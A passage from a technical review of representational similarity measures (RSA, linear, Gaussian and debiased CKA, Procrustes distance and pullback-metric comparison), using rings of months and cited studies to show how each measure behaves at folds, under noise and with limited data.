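The full method beat Euclidean distance by 5.1 to 6.1 points. It also gained 4.8 to 5.1 points when Xu and colleagues scored only the multiple-choice answers, so the gain doesn't depend on judging similarity with another model's embeddings.

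Compared with Euclidean distance, rescaling alone added 2.2 to 2.4 points and path length alone added 3.5 to 3.7. Xu and colleagues credit path length with only 1 to 1.5 points, the difference between the second and third rows, but the third row also removes the rescaling. The contribution of path length is still uncertain, because their own graph without rescaling gained only 1.2 to 1.7 points over Euclidean distance in a separate test.

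The full method gained 11.1 to 11.7 points in the quarter of pairs with the highest ratio of path length to straight-line distance, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points in the quarter with the lowest. Some of this difference is inevitable, because two measures that give nearly the same distances will rank personas in nearly the same way. Path length was usually right when the two rankings differed, which is the more informative result. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of curvature. The path includes the rescaling, so two personas that differ in an unusual direction could have a high ratio even on a flat manifold.

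These path lengths are also probably not accurate geodesic distances. Xu and colleagues estimate that the persona manifold has between 15 and 23 dimensions. A grid with only two points along each of 20 dimensions would need about a million personas, and they had 2,000. Changing the number of neighbours altered the scores by at most 1.3 points, so the ranking is fairly stable, but it could be stable even if the lengths are inaccurate.

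## Representational similarity analysis and the distance inside it

A table of path lengths describes one representation. To compare two, neuroscientists most often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates one table of distances with another. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced it as a way to compare brain recordings, computational models and behaviour without matching individual neurons to model units. RSA works with any distance, straight-line or geodesic, so any error that distance introduces at a fold carries over into the comparison.

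### From activity to a single score

The method has three steps:

1. Present the same N inputs to both systems and record the activation vector for each input.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of inputs. The result is a dissimilarity matrix (RDM), an N × N table that is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal.
3. Take the N(N − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each matrix, in the same order, and correlate the two lists.

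For the twelve months, each list has 66 entries. The lists must exclude the diagonal because it is zero in every matrix. *NeuroRA*, a Python toolbox for this kind of analysis, removes it for that reason. With squared Euclidean distances, for example, including the diagonal would raise the correlation between the plain and folded rings from 0.03 to 0.24.

In the second step, many studies use the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry*, this distance disregards the overall level of activation. It subtracts each vector's own average across units, whereas the centring described earlier subtracts the average vector across inputs. This removes a lot of information when there are few units. The plain ring has only two, so after the subtraction every month has the form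 (a, −a), and all the correlation distances are either 0 or 2. The matrix then shows two clusters, September to February and March to August, instead of an evenly spaced circle. A layer with thousands of units loses far less, but rotating its activations can still change these distances.

The 66 distances come from only twelve points, so they are not independent, and the usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply. Researchers instead shuffle the input labels of one matrix many times and check how often the shuffled correlation is as high as the real one.

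### Pearson or rank correlation

Pearson correlation is highest when one set of distances is a linear function of the other. Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank, so it equals 1 whenever both systems put the pairs in the same order. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlation for most comparisons with brain data, because a scanner may distort the distances between neural responses nonlinearly.

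They prefer a third coefficient, Kendall's τ_A, when some models predict that many distances are equal. It is the number of pairs of distances that the two matrices rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ties count as neither. Suppose a model predicts four distances in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the data give 2, 1, 3, 4. A cruder model predicts only that the first two are smaller than the last two. The Spearman correlation is higher for the crude model (0.89) than for the detailed one (0.80), although the detailed model ordered five of the six pairs correctly. Under τ_A both score 0.67.

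Stretching the distances doesn't change a rank correlation as long as they stay in the same order. The narrowly tuned calendar code described earlier, in which distances level off after two months, has a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the plain ring when both use squared distances. Its Spearman correlation is exactly 1, because months further apart in the year are still further apart in the code, if only very slightly. Measurement noise would remove this advantage. If it scrambled the order of all pairs three or more months apart, the Spearman correlation would also average about 0.74.

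Folding the ring moves opposite months from furthest apart to closest together. This reorders the distances, and no choice of correlation coefficient can undo that.

### The three rings

The table compares the folded ring with the plain and merged rings. Every geodesic row uses the true geodesic distances for those two, and only the estimate for the folded ring varies.

| Distance | Correlation | With plain ring | With merged ring |
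|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | Pearson | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Euclidean | Pearson | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Either of these | Spearman | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| True geodesic | Pearson | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Geodesic, 360 points, one false link | Pearson | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Geodesic, 12 months, 3 neighbours | Pearson | 0.18 | 0.84 |

With straight-line distances, RSA rates the folded ring as almost the same as the merged ring and unrelated to the plain one. This is because each squared distance on the folded ring equals the squared distance on the plain ring plus four times the squared distance on the merged ring, so the merged ring's pattern dominates. Yet only the merged ring has lost the difference between January and July. Correlation doesn't detect this loss because it is unaffected by a constant added to all the distances. Opposite months have the smallest distance in both matrices, which keeps the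 correlation high even though that distance is 2 on the folded ring and 0 on the merged one.

True geodesic distances reverse the result. The plain and folded rings now match perfectly because they differ only by bending and an even stretch. A single false link between January and July in the 360-point graph lowers their match to 0.74, but the plain ring is still the better match by a wide margin.

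The twelve-month graph gives the wrong answer. Its Pearson scores are slightly better than those for squared Euclidean distance, but its false links leave the pairs in the same order as the straight-line distances do, so its Spearman correlations are still −0.03 and 0.96. A researcher who wants to compare only twelve months can avoid the false links by also recording many dates in between, building the graph from all the dates, and then keeping only the 66 path lengths between the months.

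The Euclidean comparison reflects a real similarity, since the folded and merged rings both allow a linear readout that the plain ring does not. But it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.97 that both rings have lost the same information, or that the months follow one another in the same way on both.

### High scores for different shapes

RSA can also fail in the other direction, by giving a high score to representations with different shapes. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, sampled 1,000 points from a torus and flattened it into a ring. The Spearman correlation between the distance matrices of the two shapes was 0.986. A torus has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, and the flat ring has only the first. The loop around the tube is small, so losing it barely affects most distances. If the two loops represented two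 different variables, one of them could be largely lost with almost no change in the score.

Brown and Farivar then compared four people's and two monkeys' responses to 92 images, measured in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Earlier work using RSA had found the two species highly similar. Using persistent homology, they found significant differences in both clusters and loops (p < 0.001). But the human data came from functional MRI and the monkey data from electrodes, so the recording method may explain some of the difference.

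A single correlation cannot show which part of the structure two systems share. In simulations, *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* obtained positive RSA results from a one-dimensional, discrete code and null results from codes that captured additional dimensions of meaning. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) reports that RSA behaves much like centred kernel alignment and misses a sharp change at a network's final pooling layer, though measures of connectivity detect it.

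### Flattening the extremes

Lin and Kriegeskorte developed a version of RSA that is more sensitive to a representation's topology and less sensitive to exact distances. It first applies the transform mentioned earlier, which sets distances at or below a lower threshold l to 0 and distances at or above an upper threshold u to 1. A distance d between the thresholds becomes (d − l)/(u − l).

Setting l to zero and u to the largest distance only rescales the ordinary matrix. Moving the thresholds close together turns it into a table showing which inputs are neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte first replace the distances with their ranks and set the thresholds as fractions of those ranks, so l = 0.40 treats the closest 40% of pairs as identical.

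This transform never reverses the order of two distances, so it cannot repair a fold. With thresholds of 0.40 and 0.65, the folded ring still has a correlation near zero with the plain ring and about 0.96 with the merged ring.

The second part of the method can correct for a fold if the sampling is dense enough. Like Isomap, it fills a new matrix with path lengths, but it links all inputs closer than u and uses their transformed distances as the link lengths. Links shorter than l get a length of zero, so raising l can create chains of links that put distant inputs at a path length of zero from each other. No value of u works for the twelve months, because any threshold high enough to link January to February also links January to July.

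To show what the two matrices detect, Lin and Kriegeskorte invented four representations of 40 stimuli, all shaped like a figure of eight. One was flat and one was bent, and both crossed themselves. The other two were copies of these in which a tiny shift separated the strands at the crossing. In this report's terms, the crossing is a merger and the near-crossing is a fold.

Ordinary Euclidean matrices grouped the shapes by whether they were flat or bent and were barely affected by the crossing. Thresholded matrices with l = 0 and u = 0.075 reflected both differences. The geodesic matrices were most sensitive to the crossing, because it creates a shortcut that changes the path lengths between many pairs of stimuli, including pairs far from it.

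This sensitivity is useful if the crossing is real. But noise that causes a short circuit would alter just as many geodesic entries while barely changing the Euclidean matrix. The geodesic entries also depend on which other stimuli the experiment included, whereas Lin and Kriegeskorte note that the Mahalanobis distance between two stimuli does not.

### Identifying brain regions and network layers

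Invented shapes cannot show whether these matrices are better for real data, so Lin and Kriegeskorte set a task with a known answer, identifying a brain region from its matrix alone. They used functional MRI recordings of eight visual regions, from primary visual cortex to the anterior temporal lobe, in 24 people who had seen 62 colour images of faces, objects and places. For each person in turn, they averaged every region's matrix over the other 23 people, then gave each of the person's own matrices the label of the closest average. Matrices do well on this task if they differ between regions but not between people.

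They tried this with thresholds across the whole range. The most accurate pair was l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, which flattens the closest 40% and the furthest 35% of distances and keeps gradations only in the middle quarter. Many other settings did about as well, so the exact values probably matter little.

To compare types of matrix, they sampled ten pairs of thresholds of each type and estimated the uncertainty by resampling both people and images, using Schütt and colleagues' procedure for RSA. Matrices close to a neighbour table did not differ significantly from those close to the ordinary matrix (p = 0.434). Matrices with both thresholds low, which mainly record whether two images are very close neighbours, did significantly worse than either.

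The network test had the same design. Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier from different random starting weights, then identified each layer in one copy from the average matrices of the other nine. They also added Gaussian noise to the distances. The two types of matrix again did about equally well when there was little noise, but the matrices that kept more of the geometry identified layers more accurately once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 or more. This goes against one of the motives for the transform, that compressing unreliable distances would reduce the effect of noise. The result is probably because the full range of distances contains many small differences between layers, and the noise in them partly averages out.

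Discarding much of the information in a distance matrix did not reduce accuracy when noise was low, so that information is redundant for telling regions or layers apart. However, discarding it did not clearly improve accuracy either. The fMRI test covered only thresholded matrices, not geodesic ones. In the network test, the accuracy of the geodesic matrices fell as l rose, as expected if zero-length links were collapsing the paths. In plots, the best thresholded and geodesic matrices arranged the layers in a smoother sequence than the ordinary matrices did, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds for their accuracy on the same networks.

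Neither experiment was a good test of whether geodesic distances correct for folds. Sixty-two varied photographs are far too few to trace the surface on which responses to faces, objects and places might lie, and nobody knows what shape that surface should have. Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest using simpler stimuli with a predictable shape, such as stripes at many angles or motion in many directions. They see their method as mainly useful for testing theories that predict how a representation is connected without predicting exact distances, and they don't recommend replacing ordinary RSA with it.

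Even for a ring of angles, a matrix that records only which angles are neighbours can miss differences in precision. Visual neurons, for example, often represent horizontal and vertical edges more precisely than slanted ones. Geodesic distances would preserve this difference, because the ring is longer where the code is more precise, provided l is low enough not to flatten the short steps.

### A variant that uses Ricci curvature

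Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry matters*, replaced the distance inside RSA with one that depends on how densely each part of a graph is connected. They start from Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which Saidi and colleagues used to find false links. For a link of length d, the formula becomes

κ = 1 − W/d,

where W now adds up the lengths of links instead of counting them. Curvature tends to be positive for links inside a close-knit group and negative for links that bridge two groups.

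A procedure called Ricci flow then changes the length of every link from d to (1 − κ)d and repeats this with the new lengths. Links within groups shrink and bridges stretch. After 30 rounds, Torbati and colleagues take the length of the shortest path between two points, which they call the flow-metric.

The flow-metric does not estimate geodesic distance, because all links start with a length of one and the flow then exaggerates the gaps between clusters. The original distances only determine which points are linked. The metric can still help with a fold if the graph is dense. With the curvatures worked out earlier, the first round would triple the length of a single false link in the 360-point graph. In the twelve-month graph, it would double the length of the true links and leave the false ones unchanged, so the shortcut across the fold would become even shorter relative to the true path.

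Torbati and colleagues applied this to judgements of 100 computer-generated faces, half female and half male. In an online experiment, 2,710 people saw three faces at a time and chose the odd one out. The faces were either still frontal images (the 2D condition) or slowly rotating heads (the 3D condition). The researchers compared the resulting similarities with those in VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, and in versions of it they trained to predict people's choices in each condition. The trained versions predicted the choices about equally well, scoring 0.72 in 2D and 0.69 in 3D after a correction for noise in the human data.

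The correlation between people and the trained network, measured with the flow-metric, was 0.63 in the 2D condition but only 0.33 in 3D. In 3D, Euclidean distance gave 0.54 and cosine distance gave 0.43. Torbati and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to match people's choices without acquiring the same geometry, and that the usual distances largely did not reveal this mismatch.

A lower score is not necessarily more accurate, though. In 3D, the trained network no longer separated female faces clearly as a group, while people still did. Because the flow-metric magnifies clusters, this one difference would lower its score more than it would lower a Euclidean score. The flow-metric is therefore useful for detecting lost clusters, but its lower score doesn't show that the rest of the geometry differed more than the 0.54 suggests.

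The curvature values give mixed support. In the 3D condition, they formed two groups in the human graph but only one in the graphs of the trained network and the original VGG-Face. Torbati and colleagues infer that the trained network was closer to the original than to people. Yet the trained network's curvature distribution was the same distance, 0.07, from both. A second measure, based on how heat would spread through each graph, put the trained network slightly closer to people (1.69) than to the original network (1.79).

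Linking each face to between five and ten neighbours kept all the graphs connected, and the separation between people and the networks persisted with more neighbours. Torbati and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of networks, on artificial faces, with a discrete approximation to curvature. They also checked the graph comparison on a torus and a Swiss roll, and it distinguished the two shapes even after a nonlinear distortion. That check used the heat measure, so it doesn't show that correlating flow-metric matrices gives the right answer when a representation folds.

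## Centred kernel alignment: linear and Gaussian kernels

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most widely used measures in machine learning, starts from a table of similarities rather than the table of distances used in RSA. Its usual linear form makes almost the same error at a fold as RSA with straight-line distances. A Gaussian version can avoid this error, but only if it treats points on opposite sides of the fold as unrelated and the data are dense enough to give each point close neighbours.

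### Kernels, centring and the score

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two activation vectors. The two common choices are

linear: k(x, y) = x · y

Gaussian: k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Scoring every pair of N inputs gives an N × N kernel matrix, K for one network and L for the other.

Centring an N × N kernel matrix K subtracts each row's average and each column's average from its entries, then adds back the overall average. The result is HKH, where H is the identity matrix with 1/N subtracted from every entry. With a linear kernel, this is the same as subtracting the mean activation vector before taking inner products.

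Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the score as

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)].

HSIC stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. The trace, tr, here equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred matrices. CKA is therefore the cosine between these matrices, treated as lists of numbers, and ranges from 0 to 1.

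### What leaves the score unchanged

Linear CKA stays the same if we rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly scale a representation. It changes if we stretch some directions more than others, even though such a stretch loses no information and the next layer could undo it.

Some researchers have argued for this reason that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map. Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA to neural networks in 2019, disagreed, as Klabunde and colleagues report. When a layer has more units than there are inputs, almost any two representations are related by such a map, so a measure that ignored these maps would rate nearly all of them as identical. Linear maps also change how a network trains. CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds, which several earlier measures had failed to do.

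### When CKA and RSA coincide

CKA and RSA usually give different numbers, but Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. For the linear kernel, the reason is short. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

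The first term is constant along row i and the second is constant along column j, so centring removes both and leaves HDH = −2HKH. The cosine between two centred tables of squared distances therefore equals linear CKA. Williams reports in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025) that the equivalence also holds for nonlinear versions of both methods.

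Ordinary RSA with a Pearson correlation subtracts one overall average, whereas linear CKA subtracts row and column averages. RSA also leaves out the diagonal. On the rings of months, every row has the same average, so the two measures differ only in whether they include the diagonal. Linear CKA between the plain and folded rings is therefore 0.24, the same as their Pearson correlation with the diagonal included.

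### Linear CKA on the rings

Let the folded ring's second pair of coordinates have any amplitude a, instead of 2. For two dates separated by an angle D, the linear kernels are

- plain ring: cos D
- folded ring: cos D + a² cos 2D
- merged ring: cos 2D.

Each averages zero around the year, so centring changes nothing. Over N evenly spaced dates, with N at least 5, the squares of cos D and cos 2D each add up to N/2, and the product cos D cos 2D adds up to zero. The folded ring's CKA is therefore

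1/√(1 + a⁴) with the plain ring and a²/√(1 + a⁴) with the merged ring.

| Amplitude a | With plain ring | With merged ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The formulas do not depend on N, so more data cannot change the scores. In every row of the table, January and July are exactly 2 apart and each of the twelve months has its own position. Yet at a = 10, CKA gives a near-perfect score when comparing the ring with one in which January and July are the same point.

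A formula from Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, shows the cause. It writes linear CKA as a sum over principal components:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (λᵢ/‖λ‖) (μⱼ/‖μ‖) Mᵢⱼ.

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i in one network, μⱼ is the variance along component j in the other, and ‖λ‖ and ‖μ‖ are the square roots of the summed squares of these variances. Mᵢⱼ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the two components' patterns across the inputs match. A component that both networks share is weighted by the product of its variances in the two networks, which is the square of its variance if the two are equal.

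The folded ring's first pair of coordinates, which distinguishes January from July, holds 20% of the variance but only 1/17, or 6%, of the squared variance. The effect can be far stronger in a language model. Suppose one of a layer's 768 units holds 41% of the variance, the share Parupudi found for GPT-2's largest dimension, and the other units share the rest equally. That unit then holds 99.7% of the squared variance, so linear CKA would depend almost entirely on it.

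### Moving a few points

Between 2022 and 2023, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the points can change CKA sharply. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari's group could raise or lower the score almost at will without changing the network's behaviour.

For example, suppose we add a third coordinate to the plain ring that equals 10 for July and 0 for every other month. CKA between the original ring and this version is only 0.22. But if the next layer gives the third coordinate zero weight, its output for each month is unchanged. The low score correctly reflects that July has moved far from the other months. It misleads only if someone takes it as evidence that the network now computes something different.

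### Noise can lower the score or raise it

Unrelated activity can have the same effect. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalised each new network for resembling an earlier one, to find new solutions to familiar tasks. They showed that CKA would make a poor penalty because a network could keep an exact copy of the earlier solution and still bring its CKA with the earlier network close to zero by adding strong noise in other units.

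Suppose the noisy units far outnumber the inputs. The noise vectors for two different inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so noise adds a large number to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and comparatively little elsewhere. As the noise grows, the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and its CKA with the noise-free representation approaches

√[R / (N − 1)],

where R is the noise-free representation's participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions. This agrees with Qian and Pehlevan's bound, which is of order √(k/N) for activity that fills k dimensions. The plain ring has R = 2, so its CKA with a noisy copy of itself would fall towards 0.43 for twelve months and 0.07 for 360 dates. A linear regression that predicts the earlier network from the new one ignores the extra noise and still succeeds perfectly, so Qian and Pehlevan used that as their penalty instead.

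Noise can also make unrelated representations look similar. When both networks have many more units than there are inputs, random activity gives each of them a kernel matrix close to the identity, and the two matrices match. For independent random activity in P₁ and P₂ units, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote simplifies to

CKA ≈ √[P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)] × √[P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1)].

With 720 images, this gives 0.12 for 100 units on each side and 0.93 for 10,000 units, although the activity is pure noise in both cases.

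### The debiased estimator

The diagonal causes this inflation, and it only compares each input with itself. The debiased version of CKA therefore sets the diagonal to zero before centring and keeps it at zero afterwards. Because each row now has one entry fewer, the centring needs slightly different averages. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, give the new off-diagonal entries as

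Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(N − 2) − rⱼ/(N − 2) + T/[(N − 1)(N − 2)],

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and T is the sum of all entries. Debiased CKA is the cosine between two matrices treated this way. It can be negative, and it averages about zero for unrelated representations.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of units (from 0.07 to 0.71, according to the approximation above), while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

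They then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings from people who had viewed the same images, 720 for functional MRI and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, and it rose in the same way after the researchers shuffled which brain response belonged to which image. The rise could therefore easily be mistaken for a finding about the brain. The correct pairing scored slightly higher than the shuffled one for MRI and no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data, slightly positive for correctly paired MRI data, and zero for correctly paired MEG data. Some researchers train networks to raise their CKA with brain recordings, and Murphy and colleagues note that these studies do not specify that they used the debiased version.

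Wang and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 captions, averaged its activations over the text it generated, and compared the results with an image model's representations of the matching pictures. Adding random noise to the language model's vectors raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA, and shuffling the captions and pictures had the same effect.

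Debiasing does not correct the CKA scores of a folded ring, because the large second pair of coordinates also dominates the off-diagonal entries. With 360 dates, debiased CKA is still 0.24 between the folded and plain rings and 0.97 between the folded and merged rings. With only the twelve months, the values are 0.03 and 0.97, the same as for RSA without the diagonal. The first value is lower with the months because the correction assumes a random sample of dates, whereas the months are evenly spaced.

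Debiasing also removes only part of the effect of noise. One example compares the plain ring at 360 dates with a copy that has 1,000 extra units of pure noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each unit, ordinary CKA is about 0.77 and debiased CKA is about 0.91. At a standard deviation of 0.3, they fall to about 0.19 and 0.24. Debiasing removes the diagonal but leaves the random inner products between different inputs, which at the higher noise level are much larger than the ring's own.

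### Too few neurons

Recording few neurons can bias CKA in the opposite direction. An electrode array records a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area, and Kang and colleagues showed that this makes CKA underestimate how similar the full population is to a model. The principal components of a small sample point in different directions from those of the population, so they match the model's components less well.

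The size of the error depends on the dimension of the activity. Suppose each recorded neuron responds to a random mixture of k equally strong dimensions, and there are many inputs. The CKA between n such neurons and the full population is then about

1/√[1 + (k + 1)/n].

With 100 neurons, this is 0.99 for two dimensions but only 0.71 for 100 dimensions, even though the neurons come from the population they are compared with. Debiasing doesn't help, because it corrects for having few inputs rather than few neurons.

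Kang and colleagues' correction assumes that the population's variances follow a power law. It estimates the rate of decay from the recorded neurons, calculates how much sampling should have blurred each component, and finds the original overlaps that best explain the blurred ones. The method substantially corrected the bias in recordings from primate visual cortex. However, it can recover only the leading components, and its results depend on the power law describing the population well.

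### The Gaussian kernel

Changing the kernel can correct for a fold. If the bandwidth is very wide, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − d²/2σ². Centring removes the 1, and CKA ignores the overall scale of what remains, so the result approaches linear CKA. If the bandwidth is narrow, only close neighbours have a similarity above zero, and all distant pairs count as equally dissimilar.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino credit Williams with linking the Gaussian kernel to Lin and Kriegeskorte's version of RSA, which treats all distances above an upper threshold as equal. One minus a Gaussian similarity also rises with distance and then levels off, so the kernel acts as a smooth version of that threshold.

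On the folded ring, the bandwidth has to be well below 2, the distance between January and July. The table gives scores for 360 dates. Unlike linear CKA, Gaussian CKA with a fixed bandwidth depends on the scale of each representation, so the plain and merged rings are enlarged to make one day's step the same length on all three rings.

| Kernel | January–July similarity on folded ring | CKA with plain ring | CKA with merged ring |
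|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The ranking reverses between σ = 2 and σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the kernel no longer links dates across the fold, and the folded ring matches the plain one. The merged ring still scores 0.68 because neighbouring dates are close together on both the merged and plain rings. Researchers don't know the size of the gap in real data, so they would do better to report scores over a range of bandwidths than to choose one. A reversal like this suggests that a representation might be folded.

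The Gaussian kernel does not add up steps along the manifold, as geodesic distance does. A score of 1.00 means that each date has the same neighbours at the same distances in both rings, but the kernel does not estimate how far January is from July along the ring.

### The cost in data

A narrow kernel is informative only when points have close neighbours. With only the twelve months, adjacent months on the folded ring have a similarity of 0.0002 at σ = 0.5, so its kernel matrix is almost exactly the identity. The same is true of the enlarged plain ring, so the CKA between the two rings is 1.00, and it would still be 1.00 if we shuffled the months on one of them. Noise in many units causes the same failure, regardless of the number of dates. The noise in the earlier 1,000-unit example adds about 20 to every squared distance, which divides each off-diagonal similarity by e⁴⁰ at this bandwidth.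 Ordinary CKA between any two such representations is then close to 1.

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested how many ImageNet images CKA needs to give stable scores. They scaled every activation vector to length one and compared 64 vision models on increasingly large sets of images. Linear CKA and the wider Gaussian kernels needed about 10,000 images, and the kernel with σ = 0.2 needed 30,000. Even with 30,000 images, the scores from that kernel varied slightly more between random subsets than linear CKA's did with 10,000.

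A bandwidth of 0.4 was too wide to isolate local structure, and its results were much closer to linear CKA's. For unit vectors, the kernel similarity falls to half its maximum at a cosine of 0.89 when σ is 0.4, and at 0.97 when σ is 0.2.

Ciernik and colleagues asked whether pairs of models that look similar on one dataset also look similar on others, and some of their conclusions depended on the kernel. Under both kernels, the training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. With linear CKA, similarities were more consistent among models trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, than among those trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000, but the ImageNet-21k models were more consistent under the narrow Gaussian kernel. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that distinguishing thousands of fine categories requires detail that mainly affects local similarities.

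### What a very narrow kernel measures

With enough data, we can let the bandwidth shrink towards zero. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino proved that Gaussian CKA then depends only on how much each network stretches small changes in the input at each point. The pullback metric, a matrix G(p), records this stretching at each input p. In the limit, the score is proportional to

∫ 1/√det Ḡ(p) dp,

where Ḡ is the average of the two networks' matrices and the integral runs over the inputs. The bending of the representation in activation space has dropped out.

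The limit holds only if different inputs have different positions. On the merged ring, January and July have a similarity of 1 at every bandwidth. This helps distinguish folds from mergers. With the rings enlarged as before, the score between the folded and merged rings approaches 1/√2, or about 0.71, rather than the 1 that the formula alone would give.

For two curves that a network traces at constant speeds v and v′, the limiting score is

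√[2vv′ / (v² + v′²)].

At its original size, the plain ring has a speed of 1, and the folded ring has a speed of √17. These speeds give a score of 0.68, which is low only because the rings differ in size.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino object to how CKA treats stretching. Suppose one copy of a flat sheet has all its lengths doubled, and another has its lengths doubled in one direction and halved in the other. Only the first copy keeps the original's shape, but narrow Gaussian CKA gives both a score of 0.8 with the original. Averaging the two matrices mixes up changes in size with changes in shape.

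Setting the bandwidth in proportion to each representation's typical distance fixes part of this problem. The doubled sheet then scores 1, and the distorted one scores about 0.76. But a single rescaling cannot correct for a network that stretches some regions of its inputs more than others. The integral also gives the least weight to the regions that both networks stretch the most, where they separate similar inputs most widely.

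## Comparing intrinsic geometry directly with pullback metrics

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino introduce metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares two networks' pullback metrics directly, whereas very narrow Gaussian CKA averages them. They mainly compare MSA with Procrustes distance, which depends on the points' positions in activation space.

### Procrustes distance

To define this distance, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, centre both clouds of points before finding the rotation or reflection Q that leaves the smallest mismatch:

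d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one network has fewer units, extra columns of zeros make the sizes match. A second version ignores overall size and reports an angle, whose cosine is the largest possible value of ⟨X, YQ⟩/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖), where ⟨ ⟩ adds up the products of matching entries.

Both versions obey the triangle inequality, so two networks that are close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Williams and colleagues point out that the usual RSA and CKA scores lack this property, which many clustering algorithms rely on.

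The best rotation between the plain and folded rings matches the folded ring's first pair of coordinates exactly but leaves each month 2 away from its counterpart, which gives an angle of 63°. The merged ring lines up with the larger second pair, which leaves each month 1.41 away and gives an angle of 27°. Procrustes therefore makes the same error at the fold as linear CKA, placing the merged ring closer to the folded ring than the plain ring is. The error is milder, with cosines of 0.45 for the plain ring and 0.89 for the merged ring, compared with 0.24 and 0.97 under linear CKA.

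### The pullback metric

Suppose a layer has three units that output x, y and xy. Its Jacobian J lists how fast each unit changes with each input, with one row per unit and one column per input. At x = 1, y = 2, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The pullback metric is

G = JᵀJ,

which here has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). A small input step v moves the activations by a distance of √(vᵀGv). A step of 0.01 in x therefore moves them by 0.01 × √5, or about 0.022, and the same step in y moves them by 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014.

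The off-diagonal entry, 2, measures how much the two movements overlap. Changing x and changing y are perpendicular steps in the input, but they move the activations in directions only 51° apart. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) treats off-diagonal entries as local correlations between task variables. If the entry is zero, changing the two variables moves the activations in perpendicular directions.

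The eigenvalues of this G are 6 and 1. The layer stretches small steps in the direction (2, 1) by √6, or about 2.4, and doesn't change the length of steps in the direction (1, −2). Rotating the activations, or bending the surface they lie on without stretching it, changes J but not G. A flat sheet and a Swiss roll can therefore have the same pullback metric at every point.

### From two metrics to one score

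Let G and G′ be two networks' pullback metrics at the same input. Their generalised eigenvalues are the numbers λ for which some direction v satisfies

Gv = λG′v.

Each λ is the squared length of a small step in the first network divided by its squared length in the second. The largest and smallest λ are the extremes of this ratio over all directions. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino define the spectral ratio distance as

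d_SR = 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max).

The distance is 0 when the first network's steps are longer than the second's by the same factor in every direction, and it approaches 1 when the factors differ greatly. If the second layer outputs x and y, G′ is the identity matrix, the generalised eigenvalues are 6 and 1, and the distance is 1 − √(1/6), or 0.59. Changing the units of the inputs alters both matrices but not the eigenvalues.

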